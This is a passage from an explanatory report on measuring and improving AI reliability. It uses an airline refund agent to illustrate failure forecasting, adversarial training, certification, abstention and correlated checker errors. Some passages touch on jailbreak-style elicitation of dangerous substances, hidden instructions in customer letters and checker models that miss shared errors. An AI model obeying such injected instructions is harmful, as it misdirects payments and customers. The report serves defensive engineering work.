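where $x_t$ is the number of miles driven that month and $\alpha$ sets the starting rate. If $\beta$ is negative, disengagements per mile are falling.

In a Poisson model, the variance of a count equals its average. Real counts often vary more, because a bad month can bring many related failures. Pan and colleagues measured the excess with a ratio, $\phi$, which is about 1 if the Poisson assumption holds. They multiplied the standard error of each trend by $\sqrt{\phi}$.

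| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | $\phi$ | Clear trend after the correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | 2.03 | No |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | 1.09 | Yes, improving |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | 2.99 | Yes, improving |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | 1.12 | No |

Waymo's estimated trend, $\beta$, is −0.021. Its standard error is 0.011 before the correction, so the estimate is almost two standard errors below zero and looks like a modest improvement. The correction raises the standard error to 0.016, so the trend could easily be due to chance. Pan and colleagues conclude that the honest course was to keep monitoring Waymo rather than report progress.

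The table also shows why failure counts should be divided by miles driven. Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile. Even the rates are a poor basis for ranking the companies, since they may have tested on different roads. The correction accounts for clustering but doesn't explain it, and the monthly totals hide differences between vehicles. The data are now seven years old, so they help illustrate the method but are weak evidence about today's cars.

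### Concentrating the tests

Most requests in a random test are ones that the agent handles easily. Suppose that one request in 5,000 concerns a ticket bought partly with a voucher, on a flight that the airline then cancelled, and that the agent gets 20 percent of these wrong. It makes this mistake once in 25,000 requests, or about five times a year, which uses up 40 percent of the airline's limit of one in 10,000.

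A random test of 10,000 requests would contain about two such tickets and would have a 67 percent chance of showing no failure on them. The airline would need 75,000 random requests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. If it deliberately writes requests with this combination, it needs only 14, because the chance that all 14 succeed is $0.8^{14}$, or about 4 percent.

If the system fails on 20% of requests that meet the rare condition, a team that tests 200 of them could expect about 40 failures and estimate the failure rate to within about six percentage points. Waiting for 200 to arrive naturally would take a million requests, which the system would need more than eight years to receive.

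The airline must then weight the results by how often each condition occurs:

$$p = \sum_j w_j\, p_j$$

Here $w_j$ is the share of real requests in condition $j$, which the airline can take from its records, and $p_j$ is the failure rate in that condition, which it measures with designed tests. Without the weights, 40 failures in 200 voucher tests and none in 2,000 ordinary ones would give a failure rate of 1.8 percent. With the weights, the voucher failures add 0.004 percentage points to the overall rate.

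The same formula gives a target for a fix. If the airline wants failures on voucher tickets to use up no more than a tenth of its limit, the agent must fail on fewer than 5 percent of those tickets. By the rule of three, the airline could show this with 60 voucher tests and no failures. With random testing, it would need 300,000 requests without a failure to show that the agent's overall failure rate was below a tenth of the limit.

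All this requires someone to think of voucher tickets on cancelled flights. Engineers can rely less on imagination by listing factors and combining them systematically. Four factors, such as language, ticket type, attachment quality and the state of the payments tool, have 81 combinations if each has three settings. A well-chosen set of nine tests includes every pair of settings from different factors, such as a blurred photograph with a payment timeout. But those nine tests include only a third of the combinations of any three factors, and the Santa Monica collision involved at least three. For factors that vary continuously, such as the amount of blur, Pan and colleagues recommend statistical designs that spread the tests evenly over the range.

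Engineers can also use accelerated testing, which makes failures more frequent. According to Pan and colleagues, *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three forms of it.

| Form of acceleration | What engineers do | Refund agent's example |
|---|---|---|
| Use rate | Run more tasks in less time | Replay three months of requests in a weekend |
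| Input data | Add errors, attacks or an unusual mix of cases | Make half the receipts forged or blurred |
| Environment | Impose difficult surroundings | Change the booking database's format and make tools fail |

Replaying requests faster doesn't change their mix, so the airline can read the failure rate directly from the results. The other two forms raise the failure rate artificially, and engineers have to convert the result back to normal conditions. A manufacturer that tests electronic parts in an oven can often do this using a known relation between heat and wear. For AI systems, engineers have only rough relations, such as the one between a model's error rate on images with random noise and the distance to the nearest adversarial image. If they know how common each condition is in use, they can weight the results accordingly. Otherwise, an accelerated test shows how the agent fails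 and whether its safeguards respond, but not how often it will fail in use.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

A language model's answers vary, so a request it handles correctly once may still have a small chance of going wrong. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these small chances to predict failures in much larger samples of requests than they tested.

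They begin by measuring each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds to that particular query with the unwanted behavior. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of queries grows. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one query in $n$ exceeds. The method assumes that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\, n^{-k}$$

for some positive constants $C$ and $k$, which the team estimates from the ten riskiest queries in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives some grounds for expecting this pattern.

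Suppose the airline finds that one request in 100 has at least a 0.01 percent chance of producing a wrong payment, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1 percent chance. For these chances, $-\ln Q$ is 9.21 and 6.91, so going from one request in 100 to one in 1,000 multiplies the value by 0.75. If that pattern continues, the value is 5.18 for one request in 10,000 and 3.89 for one in 100,000, which correspond to chances of 0.6 and 2 percent. The airline would learn that some of next year's requests may be quite risky, even if it has not yet seen a wrong payment.

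Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a developer overconfident.

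But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the misses must often have been large. The forecasts can depend heavily on which ten queries happen to be the riskiest. The method also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt. It can therefore predict what happens as the system receives more requests like those in the test, but it can't predict the effect of a new fare rule or a determined fraudster.

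Forecasting would also be expensive for the airline. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the chance of one specific harmful answer directly from the model's token probabilities. But many different sequences of steps can lead to a wrong refund, so the airline would have to run each request repeatedly, and measuring a chance of 0.01 percent takes tens of thousands of runs. The forecasts are more useful for choosing which requests to investigate than as proof of a low failure rate.

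### Why an update weakens old evidence

The 30,000 clean requests are evidence only about the version of the agent that handled them, since retraining can fix some errors and introduce others. Waymo likewise decides whether each new software release is ready for the road and checks afterwards against the accumulated crash data.

Waymo's experience also shows that developers need evidence that a fix works. By June 29, 2026, the company had updated every driverless vehicle with software meant to keep it out of freeway construction zones. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Waymo said none of them caused a collision or injury. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state barred the company's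 cars from freeways from November 11 because of "recurring incursions". Waymo then stopped freeway trips everywhere and recalled 4,488 vehicles.

Those 11 incidents show that the update did not solve the problem, but outsiders cannot tell whether it reduced the rate without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove before and after it. Waymo's December 2025 recall, for cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on too soon, is similarly hard to judge. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the regulator began examining that fix on November 6, 2026, because most of the known incidents had happened after it. But the cars had been driving for nearly a year since the fix, so more incidents could have happened after it than before even if the rate had fallen.

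By the rule of three, showing that a fix has lowered a failure rate at all takes a failure-free run about three times as long as the average gap between failures before the fix. For the voucher problem, that means 75,000 ordinary requests, or seven and a half months. Designed tests would need 14 voucher requests, although the airline would still have to check that the fix had not caused errors elsewhere.

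Old test results keep some value if the change is small. An airline that edits one sentence of the agent's instructions has less reason to start again than one that replaces the model, but no formula determines how much it can rely on the old results. The airline can learn more by running both versions on the same stored requests and having clerks check every case in which the payments differ. If the versions disagree on 150 requests out of 30,000, the clerks can check them in about 13 hours at five minutes each. They will miss any mistake that both versions make, so this comparison works only if the old version's errors are already known.

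Frequent updates make such comparisons unavoidable. An airline that changes its agent every month gets only 10,000 requests on each version. Even a month without failures would only put an upper bound of three in 10,000 on the failure rate, which is three times the rate the airline is willing to accept.

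## Training a model to withstand change and attack

Each time the airline retrains its agent, some of the old test results stop applying, so its engineers should decide which failure they want to reduce before retraining. They have four main options: broader data, altered copies of existing data, extra weight on the groups of cases where the agent does worst, and training on adversarial inputs. These reduce different failures, and some lower accuracy elsewhere.

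### Broader data, altered copies and weak groups

The simplest way to fix codeshare errors is to add more codeshare tickets to the training data. Engineers can also take a model that another developer has pretrained on a large and varied collection of data, then fine-tune it by training it further on their own task. An airline that rents a language model gets one that is already pretrained.

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as receipts that engineers have blurred, tilted or darkened. Each copy keeps the original's label, which is correct only if the change does not affect the right answer. If the blur hides the amount on a receipt, the label should change from "pay $400" to "refer to staff", because the original label would train the model to guess.

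Worst-group training minimizes the loss of whichever group does worst, instead of the average loss:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; R_g(\theta)$$

where $R_g$ is the average loss on group $g$. Suppose engineers could train a second version of the agent that fails on 3 percent of ordinary requests and 10 percent of codeshare requests, compared with 1 and 40 percent now. Worst-group training would favor the second version, because its worst group fails much less often. But while codeshare tickets make up 1 percent of the traffic, monthly failures would rise from 139 to 307. Once the new partnership raises the share to 20 percent, they would fall from 880 to 440. The two versions break even at about 6 percent. The method also helps only groups that engineers have thought to define.

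*A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023), the technical paper by the Stanford team that CSET funded, compares these options. The team analyzed 234 published models and 287 that it trained itself, on satellite images and pictures of animals and tissue samples. It averaged its five measurements into a score from 0 to 1 and compared the best model of each kind with the best standard model.

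| Change to training | Average gain in the combined score | What improved |
|---|---|---|
| Combining the outputs of up to five models | 0.12 | Everything except noticing unfamiliar inputs |
| Data augmentation | 0.08 | Almost everything, especially calibration |
| Fine-tuning a pretrained model | 0.08 | Mainly accuracy on changed data, calibration and noticing unfamiliar inputs |
| Worst-group training and similar methods | None | Calibration, slightly and on one task |

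The paper is more optimistic than CSET's summary, which reports that most changes improved one measurement at a time and that augmentation did not clearly help calibration. The difference may come from the paper's focus on the best models. Corso and colleagues chose many training settings at random, so a team that trains one augmented model may not see the gain in the table. Pretraining did not protect against everything either, as the fine-tuned models for tissue samples resisted tampering poorly.

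Worst-group training, which is meant to improve accuracy on changed data, did not do so reliably. Other settings might have worked better, but the result is a reason to try collecting more examples first.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training was the only method in the Stanford study that consistently made models more resistant to tampered images. It searches for the parameters that do best when an attacker has already made the worst allowed change to every example:

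$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change to image $x_i$, and the condition under the maximum limits the change in each pixel value to $\epsilon$. For a model that detects forged receipts, one step of training works like this:

1. The software takes a batch of receipts with known labels.
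2. It moves every pixel value slightly in the direction that increases the loss, as in the attack by Goodfellow and colleagues, and pulls back any value that has moved by more than $\epsilon$.
3. It repeats the second step, often ten times, starting from the altered receipts.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the altered receipts, using the original labels.

The software must create new alterations for every batch, because the old ones may no longer work on the updated model. Each repetition of the search takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so ten repetitions made training about ten times slower in the Stanford experiments. Developers of large models therefore use fewer. *Generalist++* (2025) cut the number from ten to three on ImageNet. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) used two to fine-tune a recent model that handles images and text. That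 run used four H100 chips and 9,000 batches of 24 images, which many companies can afford. However, a shorter search produces weaker attacks for training.

Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. The simple fraud detector described earlier added up faint clues from 1,000 patches of a receipt, and a forger could defeat it by changing every patch by 0.01. Such changes can lower the detector's score by up to 0.01 times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Adversarial training therefore shifts the weight to a few patches where forged and genuine receipts differ greatly, and the detector loses the faint clues that had helped it judge ordinary receipts.

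*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this drawback for 186 adversarially trained image classifiers by comparing each with a standard model of the same or a similar design.

| Images | Largest change allowed | Average loss of ordinary accuracy | Average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 8 of 255 brightness levels per value | 7.6 points | 53.4% |
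| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 8 levels per value | 17.5 points | 32.1% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs, 1,000 classes) | 4 levels per value | 8.5 points | 46.7% |

Only two of the adversarially trained models beat their standard counterparts, both by less than half a point. The true loss of accuracy on ImageNet may be larger than the table shows, because Bunzel took many of the standard models' accuracies from an older training recipe. On the other hand, the adversarially trained models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer methods can lose less accuracy. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tested two models that recognize where a photograph was taken. Its method raised their scores under attack from zero to 47.3 and 55.3 percent, and lowered their ordinary accuracy by less than five points. Plain adversarial training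 eventually reached 56.1 and 58.3 percent, but lowered ordinary accuracy by roughly three times as much.

These figures give a rough idea of when the trade is worthwhile. Suppose a standard ImageNet model gets every attacked image wrong, and adversarial training gains 46.7 points on attacked images and loses 8.5 on the rest. If a share $a$ of the images comes from attackers, the total number of errors falls only if

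$$46.7\,a > 8.5\,(1-a)$$

which requires $a$ to be above about 15 percent. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the threshold drops to about 2 percent. An airline that receives few tampered receipts could easily lose more from honest customers' receipts than it saves on forged ones.

Adversarial training also prepares a model only for attacks that resemble those it was trained on. The Go program KataGo and the language model defence MetaSecAlign were both trained this way, and new attacks still beat them.

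### Randomized smoothing

Certified robustness provides a proof that no change up to a certain size will alter the model's answer, which a failed search for errors cannot provide. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to get such a guarantee from any classifier. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, and returns the answer that the classifier gives most often.

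Suppose there are two possible answers, "forged" and "genuine", and the classifier labels a share $p > 1/2$ of the noisy copies "forged". An attacker who changes the image by $\delta$ shifts every noisy copy by the same amount. The majority answer stays "forged" as long as the classifier still gives that label to more than half of the shifted copies.

Many different classifiers could produce the same $p$, so the guarantee has to hold for the most fragile of them. Cohen and colleagues prove that this is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Since a share $p$ of the original cloud lies on the "forged" side, the boundary must be $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ away from the image. Moving the cloud a distance $\|\delta\|$ toward the boundary leaves this share on the "forged" side:

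$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

The share is above one half if the expression in parentheses is positive, so the answer cannot change as long as

$$\|\delta\| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the guaranteed radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or 1.16. The noise formula of Ford and colleagues has the same form, but it assumes the boundary is flat, whereas here a flat boundary is the worst case. The guarantee applies to the majority answer, not to the classifier's answer on a single copy.

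Nobody can measure $p$ exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower limit for it from 100,000 noisy copies, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture. The guarantee then holds with 99.9 percent confidence. As in the rule of three, a finite sample limits the guarantee even when every copy gets the same label. With 10,000 copies, the lower limit for $p$ would be 0.9993 at that confidence, and the radius with $\sigma = 0.5$ could not exceed 1.6.

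### What the guarantee leaves out

A radius of 1.16 is small. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. A typical ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, so an attacker who spread the change evenly could shift each one by less than one brightness level out of 255. Brightening the whole picture by 5 percent of the scale would move it a distance of about 19, far outside the guarantee.

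The guarantee also means only that the answer stays the same, even when it should change. On a low-resolution receipt, the decimal point in "$40.00" might be a single gray pixel, halfway between black and white. Erasing it moves the image by about 0.87, which is within the radius, so a model with this certificate would have to give the same answer for $40.00 and $4000.

Changes of wording are a more serious gap for the refund agent. "Please refund me" and "please don't refund me" differ by one word but have opposite meanings, while two letters with almost no words in common can mean the same. The distance between two texts is therefore a poor guide to whether their meanings match. Engineers could certify a text classifier against a fixed list of changes, such as synonym swaps, but that certificate would not cover a rewritten letter or a new hidden instruction.

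*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that the method was made for classification and typically needs tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy samples. At 10,000 samples per request, the airline would have to run its model 100 million times a month.

### Certification in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model both classifies correctly and certifies to a given radius. It has risen considerably since 2019. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) report recent ImageNet results, including those for an approach that uses an image-generating model to remove most of the noise from each copy before classifying it. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) instead build the network so that its output can never change by more than its input does.

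| Method | Accuracy without an attack | Certified at radius 0.5 | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing in 2019, with the best noise level for each radius | 67% and 57% | 49% | 37% |
| Smoothing with noise removal | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% |
| Dual smoothing, which chooses the noise level for each image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% |
| LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters | 41.0% | Not reported | 22.4% |

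Dual smoothing is useful when a developer needs a wide range of radii. At radius 2, it certifies 17 percent of images, while smoothing with a fixed noise level of 0.5 and 10,000 copies cannot certify any. LipNeXt certifies far fewer images at radius 1, but its guarantee is certain and does not require thousands of noisy copies. The comparison somewhat favors the smoothing methods because they use models with broad pretraining.

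Certification is also getting faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speed-up. The airline could reasonably consider certifying a separate image classifier, such as a forgery detector, but not the whole agent.

### Whether one kind of robustness brings another

Adversarial training would be easier to justify if resistance to small worst-case changes also helped a model handle new cameras and new hospitals. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) looked for this benefit in 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions.

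They first had to separate robustness from general accuracy. Suppose one model falls from 80 to 75 percent on changed data, and another from 90 to 76. The second still scores higher, but mostly because it started higher. Taori and colleagues therefore define effective robustness as

$$\rho(f) = A_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(A_{\text{familiar}}(f)\big)$$

where $\beta$ is the accuracy on changed data that standard models with the same familiar accuracy usually achieve.

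Effective robustness to artificial changes was a poor predictor of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, the rebuilt test set. The correlation was 0.24 for effects such as blur and fog and −0.05 for adversarial changes. Training on much larger and more varied data was the main exception to this pattern, but it gained only about one to two points for the best models, and one model trained on 300 times the usual amount of data showed no gain.

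Adversarial training helped with small differences between neighboring video frames. On one video test, adversarially trained models scored 6.7 points higher than expected from their accuracy on familiar data. But they were so much less accurate on familiar data that comparable standard models still beat them by 8.5 points on the video test.

The Stanford results were similar. For most pairs of the five measurements, differences in one accounted for less than 20 percent of the variation in the other. The clearest exception was that models that were more accurate on changed data also tended to be better calibrated.

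Both studies predate today's models. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 newer and older image models on six kinds of change, including geometric masks, noise and artistic versions of objects. Failure rates were 13.4 points lower with a tenfold increase in model size and 3.2 points lower with a tenfold increase in training data. Larger models also tended to have more data, so the 3.2-point difference partly reflects size. This is better evidence for broad improvement than the older studies, but the tests applied predetermined changes and did not adapt to each model.

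The same team also fine-tuned the older model ResNet-50 on images partly covered by semitransparent masks. The training carried over to masks with new structures but not to masks with new colors. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) studied four adversarially trained ImageNet models and found that robustness to adversarial attacks does not guarantee that a model categorizes images as humans do.

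There is less evidence for current language models. Claude Opus 4.6 got different results as a coding agent than as a screen operator. This difference is between uses, not training methods, but it is another reason to test each kind of robustness separately.

### Choosing a method by failure mode

The airline should start with the most capable pretrained model it can afford, because scale and broad pretraining have the widest benefits. It should then choose any further training to address a particular failure.

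| Failure | Training to try | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds on codeshare tickets | More codeshare examples, then extra weight if their share will grow | Failures on ordinary tickets |
| Misread amounts on blurred receipts | Augmentation with blur | Blurred photographs that customers really sent |
| Receipts altered to fool the forgery detector | Adversarial training, if attacks are common or costly enough | New attacks on the retrained detector, and honest receipts that it flags |
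| Obedience to hidden instructions | Examples of attacks, as partial protection | Adapted attacks, with payment limits in place |
| Refunds under an old fare rule | None of these: correct the policy and the labels | Past requests with recalculated refunds |

Robustness training can make the last failure worse. If the training examples are still labeled with the old refund, augmentation adds more examples with that label, and the agent will pay the wrong amount more consistently.

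Corso and colleagues suggest that engineers could combine several methods that each improve one measurement, because the measurements are mostly independent. This is plausible, but in their experiments adversarial training sometimes reduced accuracy on both ordinary and changed data. Engineers should therefore add one change at a time and rerun all the tests after each, including those for failures they were not trying to fix.

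## Designing the surrounding system to limit the damage of errors

Training can reduce the refund agent's errors but won't eliminate them, so the airline also has to decide what happens when the agent is wrong. The earliest way to limit the damage is for the agent to hand a doubtful request to a clerk before acting on it.

### Passing doubtful requests to staff

Engineers call this abstention. Suppose an early version of the agent gets 500 of 10,000 requests wrong, and the airline sends the 1,000 requests with the lowest confidence to clerks. If those 1,000 contain 60 percent of the errors, 200 errors remain among the 9,000 requests the agent handles, a rate of 2.2 percent. If they contain only 10 percent of the errors, 450 remain and the rate is still 5 percent, which is what the airline could expect from picking the 1,000 requests at random.

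The two cases differ in discrimination, which good calibration does not guarantee. An agent that reports 95 percent confidence on every request and is right 95 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help identify which requests to refer.

Teams often try to improve abstention by rescaling a model's confidence scores to match its actual accuracy. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows why this rarely helps much. Rescaling usually leaves the requests in the same order, so the same 1,000 still rank lowest. Improving the order requires a better score, such as one that combines several models.

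Rabanser and Papernot compare each model with a perfect ranking. If $a$ is the accuracy on all requests and $c$ is the share that the agent handles, the highest possible accuracy on that share is

$$\min\left(1, \frac{a}{c}\right)$$

With $a = 0.95$ and $c = 0.9$, a perfect ranking would remove every error, so the better of the two agents above falls 2.2 points short. Part of this gap may be unavoidable, because some letters do not contain enough information to determine the right refund.

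A more capable model will not necessarily refer the right cases. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on tasks where they should act and others where they should abstain. Models that acted more accurately tended to abstain less accurately, though the correlation was weak (−0.25). Only Claude Opus 4.7 was better at abstaining than at acting.

The airline can set the confidence threshold using the method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026). Engineers start with a set of test requests with known answers. For each possible threshold, they calculate an upper limit on the error rate among the requests it would accept. They then choose the most permissive threshold whose upper limit meets the target. The rule of three still applies, so a strict target requires many test requests.

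### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a list of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose the agent has to decide which of five fare rules applies to a request, and the airline wants the list to be right 95 percent of the time. Engineers take 999 past requests with known answers and score each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct rule. They sort the scores and call the 950th smallest $q$. For a new request $x$, the software lists every rule $y$ that would score $q$ or less:

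$$C(x) = \{\, y : 1 - \hat{p}(y \mid x) \le q \,\}$$

The guarantee assumes that the new request is exchangeable with the old ones, which means that every order of arrival for the 1,000 requests was equally likely. The new request's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It has a 95 percent chance of being among the lowest 950, in which case the list includes the right rule. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, though the lists are longer. The agent can act when the list contains one rule and refer the request otherwise.

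The 95 percent is an average over all requests, so the list could be right for only 60 percent of codeshare tickets. The average also may not hold for the requests on which the agent acts. If 60 percent of the lists contain a single rule and all the mistakes are among them, the agent will be wrong 8.3 percent of the time when it acts.

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, and the effects are hard to predict. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) followed eight supply-chain tasks into the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage, the share of lists that contain the right answer, fell by less than 1 percent on some tasks and more than 70 percent on others. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight tasks but barely predicted how far coverage would fall.

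The guarantee can also fail when the requests stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) found in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* that changing a model's temperature or numerical precision after calibration can break it. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), coverage fell from 90 to 74 percent when models first read unanimous wrong answers from other agents. The airline should therefore calibrate the complete system with the settings it will use.

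*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) restores some of the lost coverage by giving more weight to old prompts that resemble the new ones. That could help when codeshare tickets become more common, but not after the airline halves a refund, because the old answers would then be wrong.

### A simpler controller in reserve

Sometimes the whole agent becomes unreliable, for example when the payments tool times out more often than the operating envelope allows. The airline then needs another way to run the service. In the Simplex design, a monitor watches a complex controller that nobody can fully verify and hands control to a simple, well-tested one when necessary.

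Sha (2008) explains the principle in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* using two programs that sort a list, a slow one that is proven correct and a fast one that is unverified. A small wrapper lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, whatever errors the fast program contains.

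A steering command is usually harder to check than a sorted list. Sha proposes accepting any command that leaves the system in a state from which the simple controller could still recover. The Boeing 777, for example, has sophisticated control software and a secondary controller based on the older 747's. The sophisticated software should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary controller can handle.

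*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) applies this design to neural networks that controlled a balancing pendulum and a small rover. The networks ran on one part of the computer, and the monitor and simple controller ran on another, isolated part. The isolation protects the simple controller from crashes and intruders on the other side. Nesti and colleagues warn that switching back and forth between the networks and the simple controller can make a system unstable, and that engineers have to allow for communication delays between the two parts of the computer.

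*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the simple controller can do much less than the complex one. The airline's simple controller could be a short program that refunds ordinary tickets on flights the airline cancelled, always to the original card, and leaves everything else to clerks. The monitor might switch to it when more than 2 percent of payment calls time out, and switch back only after an hour below 1 percent. With a single threshold, the system could switch back and forth every few minutes.

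The comparison with a pendulum has limits. A monitor can calculate from a pendulum's angle and speed whether it is about to fall, but no equation shows that a letter is about to mislead the agent. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting such methods to language models an open question. The airline may also be unable to recover a payment, so it has to check each one before sending it.

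Many systems have an even simpler fallback, which is to stop. Autonomous vehicles generally do this when they are unsure, according to Fortune (2025). Stopping works well in a car park but is dangerous at a busy junction, and an aircraft in flight cannot do it at all. When Waymo's cars waited for confirmation during the San Francisco power cut, they added to the congestion. Where stopping is dangerous or impossible, the 777's secondary controller is a better model because it keeps the aircraft flying.

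Even the refund agent can leave a customer with neither a ticket nor a refund if it stops after cancelling the ticket but before sending the money. The fallback program should complete or undo any half-finished refund. It also needs enough staff to handle the requests. At five minutes each, 10,000 requests a month would take clerks 833 hours, the work of more than five full-time employees.

### When two checkers make the same mistake

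The airline could also have a second model check the first. If each model is wrong on 5 percent of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25 percent. But if the second repeats 60 percent of the first's errors, both are wrong on 3 percent. Staff who reviewed only the disagreements would then see 40 percent of the first model's errors, compared with 95 percent if the errors were independent.

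Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the checkers' error rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the chance that both err is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The 3 percent example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58. The team measured a correlation of about 0.25 between the errors of 15 models with publicly available parameters when the models judged false claims. At that correlation, two checkers with error rates of 5 percent would both err on 1.4 percent of cases, almost six times as often as if their errors were independent.

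Two copies of the same model are worse. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj (2026) found that when one copy handed work to another, both failed on 90 percent of the tasks on which either failed. With the same overlap, two checkers that each err on 5 percent of cases would both err on 4.7 percent, so the second would catch very few of the first's errors.

Buying the second model from another company helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they had different developers and designs. Gorbett and colleagues tested simple classifiers that use the models' internal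 activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. The accuracy of each classifier often mattered more than the differences between them.

Larger panels have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. The average correlation between their errors, $\bar\phi$, was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

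$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues had three models read chemical hazard statements from official web pages. The table compares majority votes with the best model in each panel.

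| Task | Models | Majority vote correct | Best model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another, first dataset (Kohli) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same task, second dataset (Kohli) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Colombian law (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*) | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Chemical hazard statements (Tunctürk and colleagues) | 3 | 98.9% | 100% |

The comparison slightly understates the value of voting, because a team may not know in advance which model will be best, and a vote protects it from choosing the worst. In the chemical study, the weakest model failed in 30 of 90 runs and the vote failed in one, although the runs covered only nine substances. The program that counts the votes can also fail. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that a 5 percent failure rate there would largely erase the vote's advantage over the middle model.

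Voting among models cannot produce the right answer when every model is wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models all missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics questions. This rate of 5.2 percent is more than twice what the correlations between pairs of models predicted, though it rests on only 17 questions. Chen also found that combining different models worked better than combining repeated answers from one model of similar quality.

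The airline can detect some shared errors without knowing the right refund. It could ask both models whether a customer is owed more than $300 and, separately, whether the customer is owed $300 or less. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. Gorbett and colleagues use such contradictions to calculate a minimum rate of shared errors, but the check misses cases where both models consistently give the same wrong answer.

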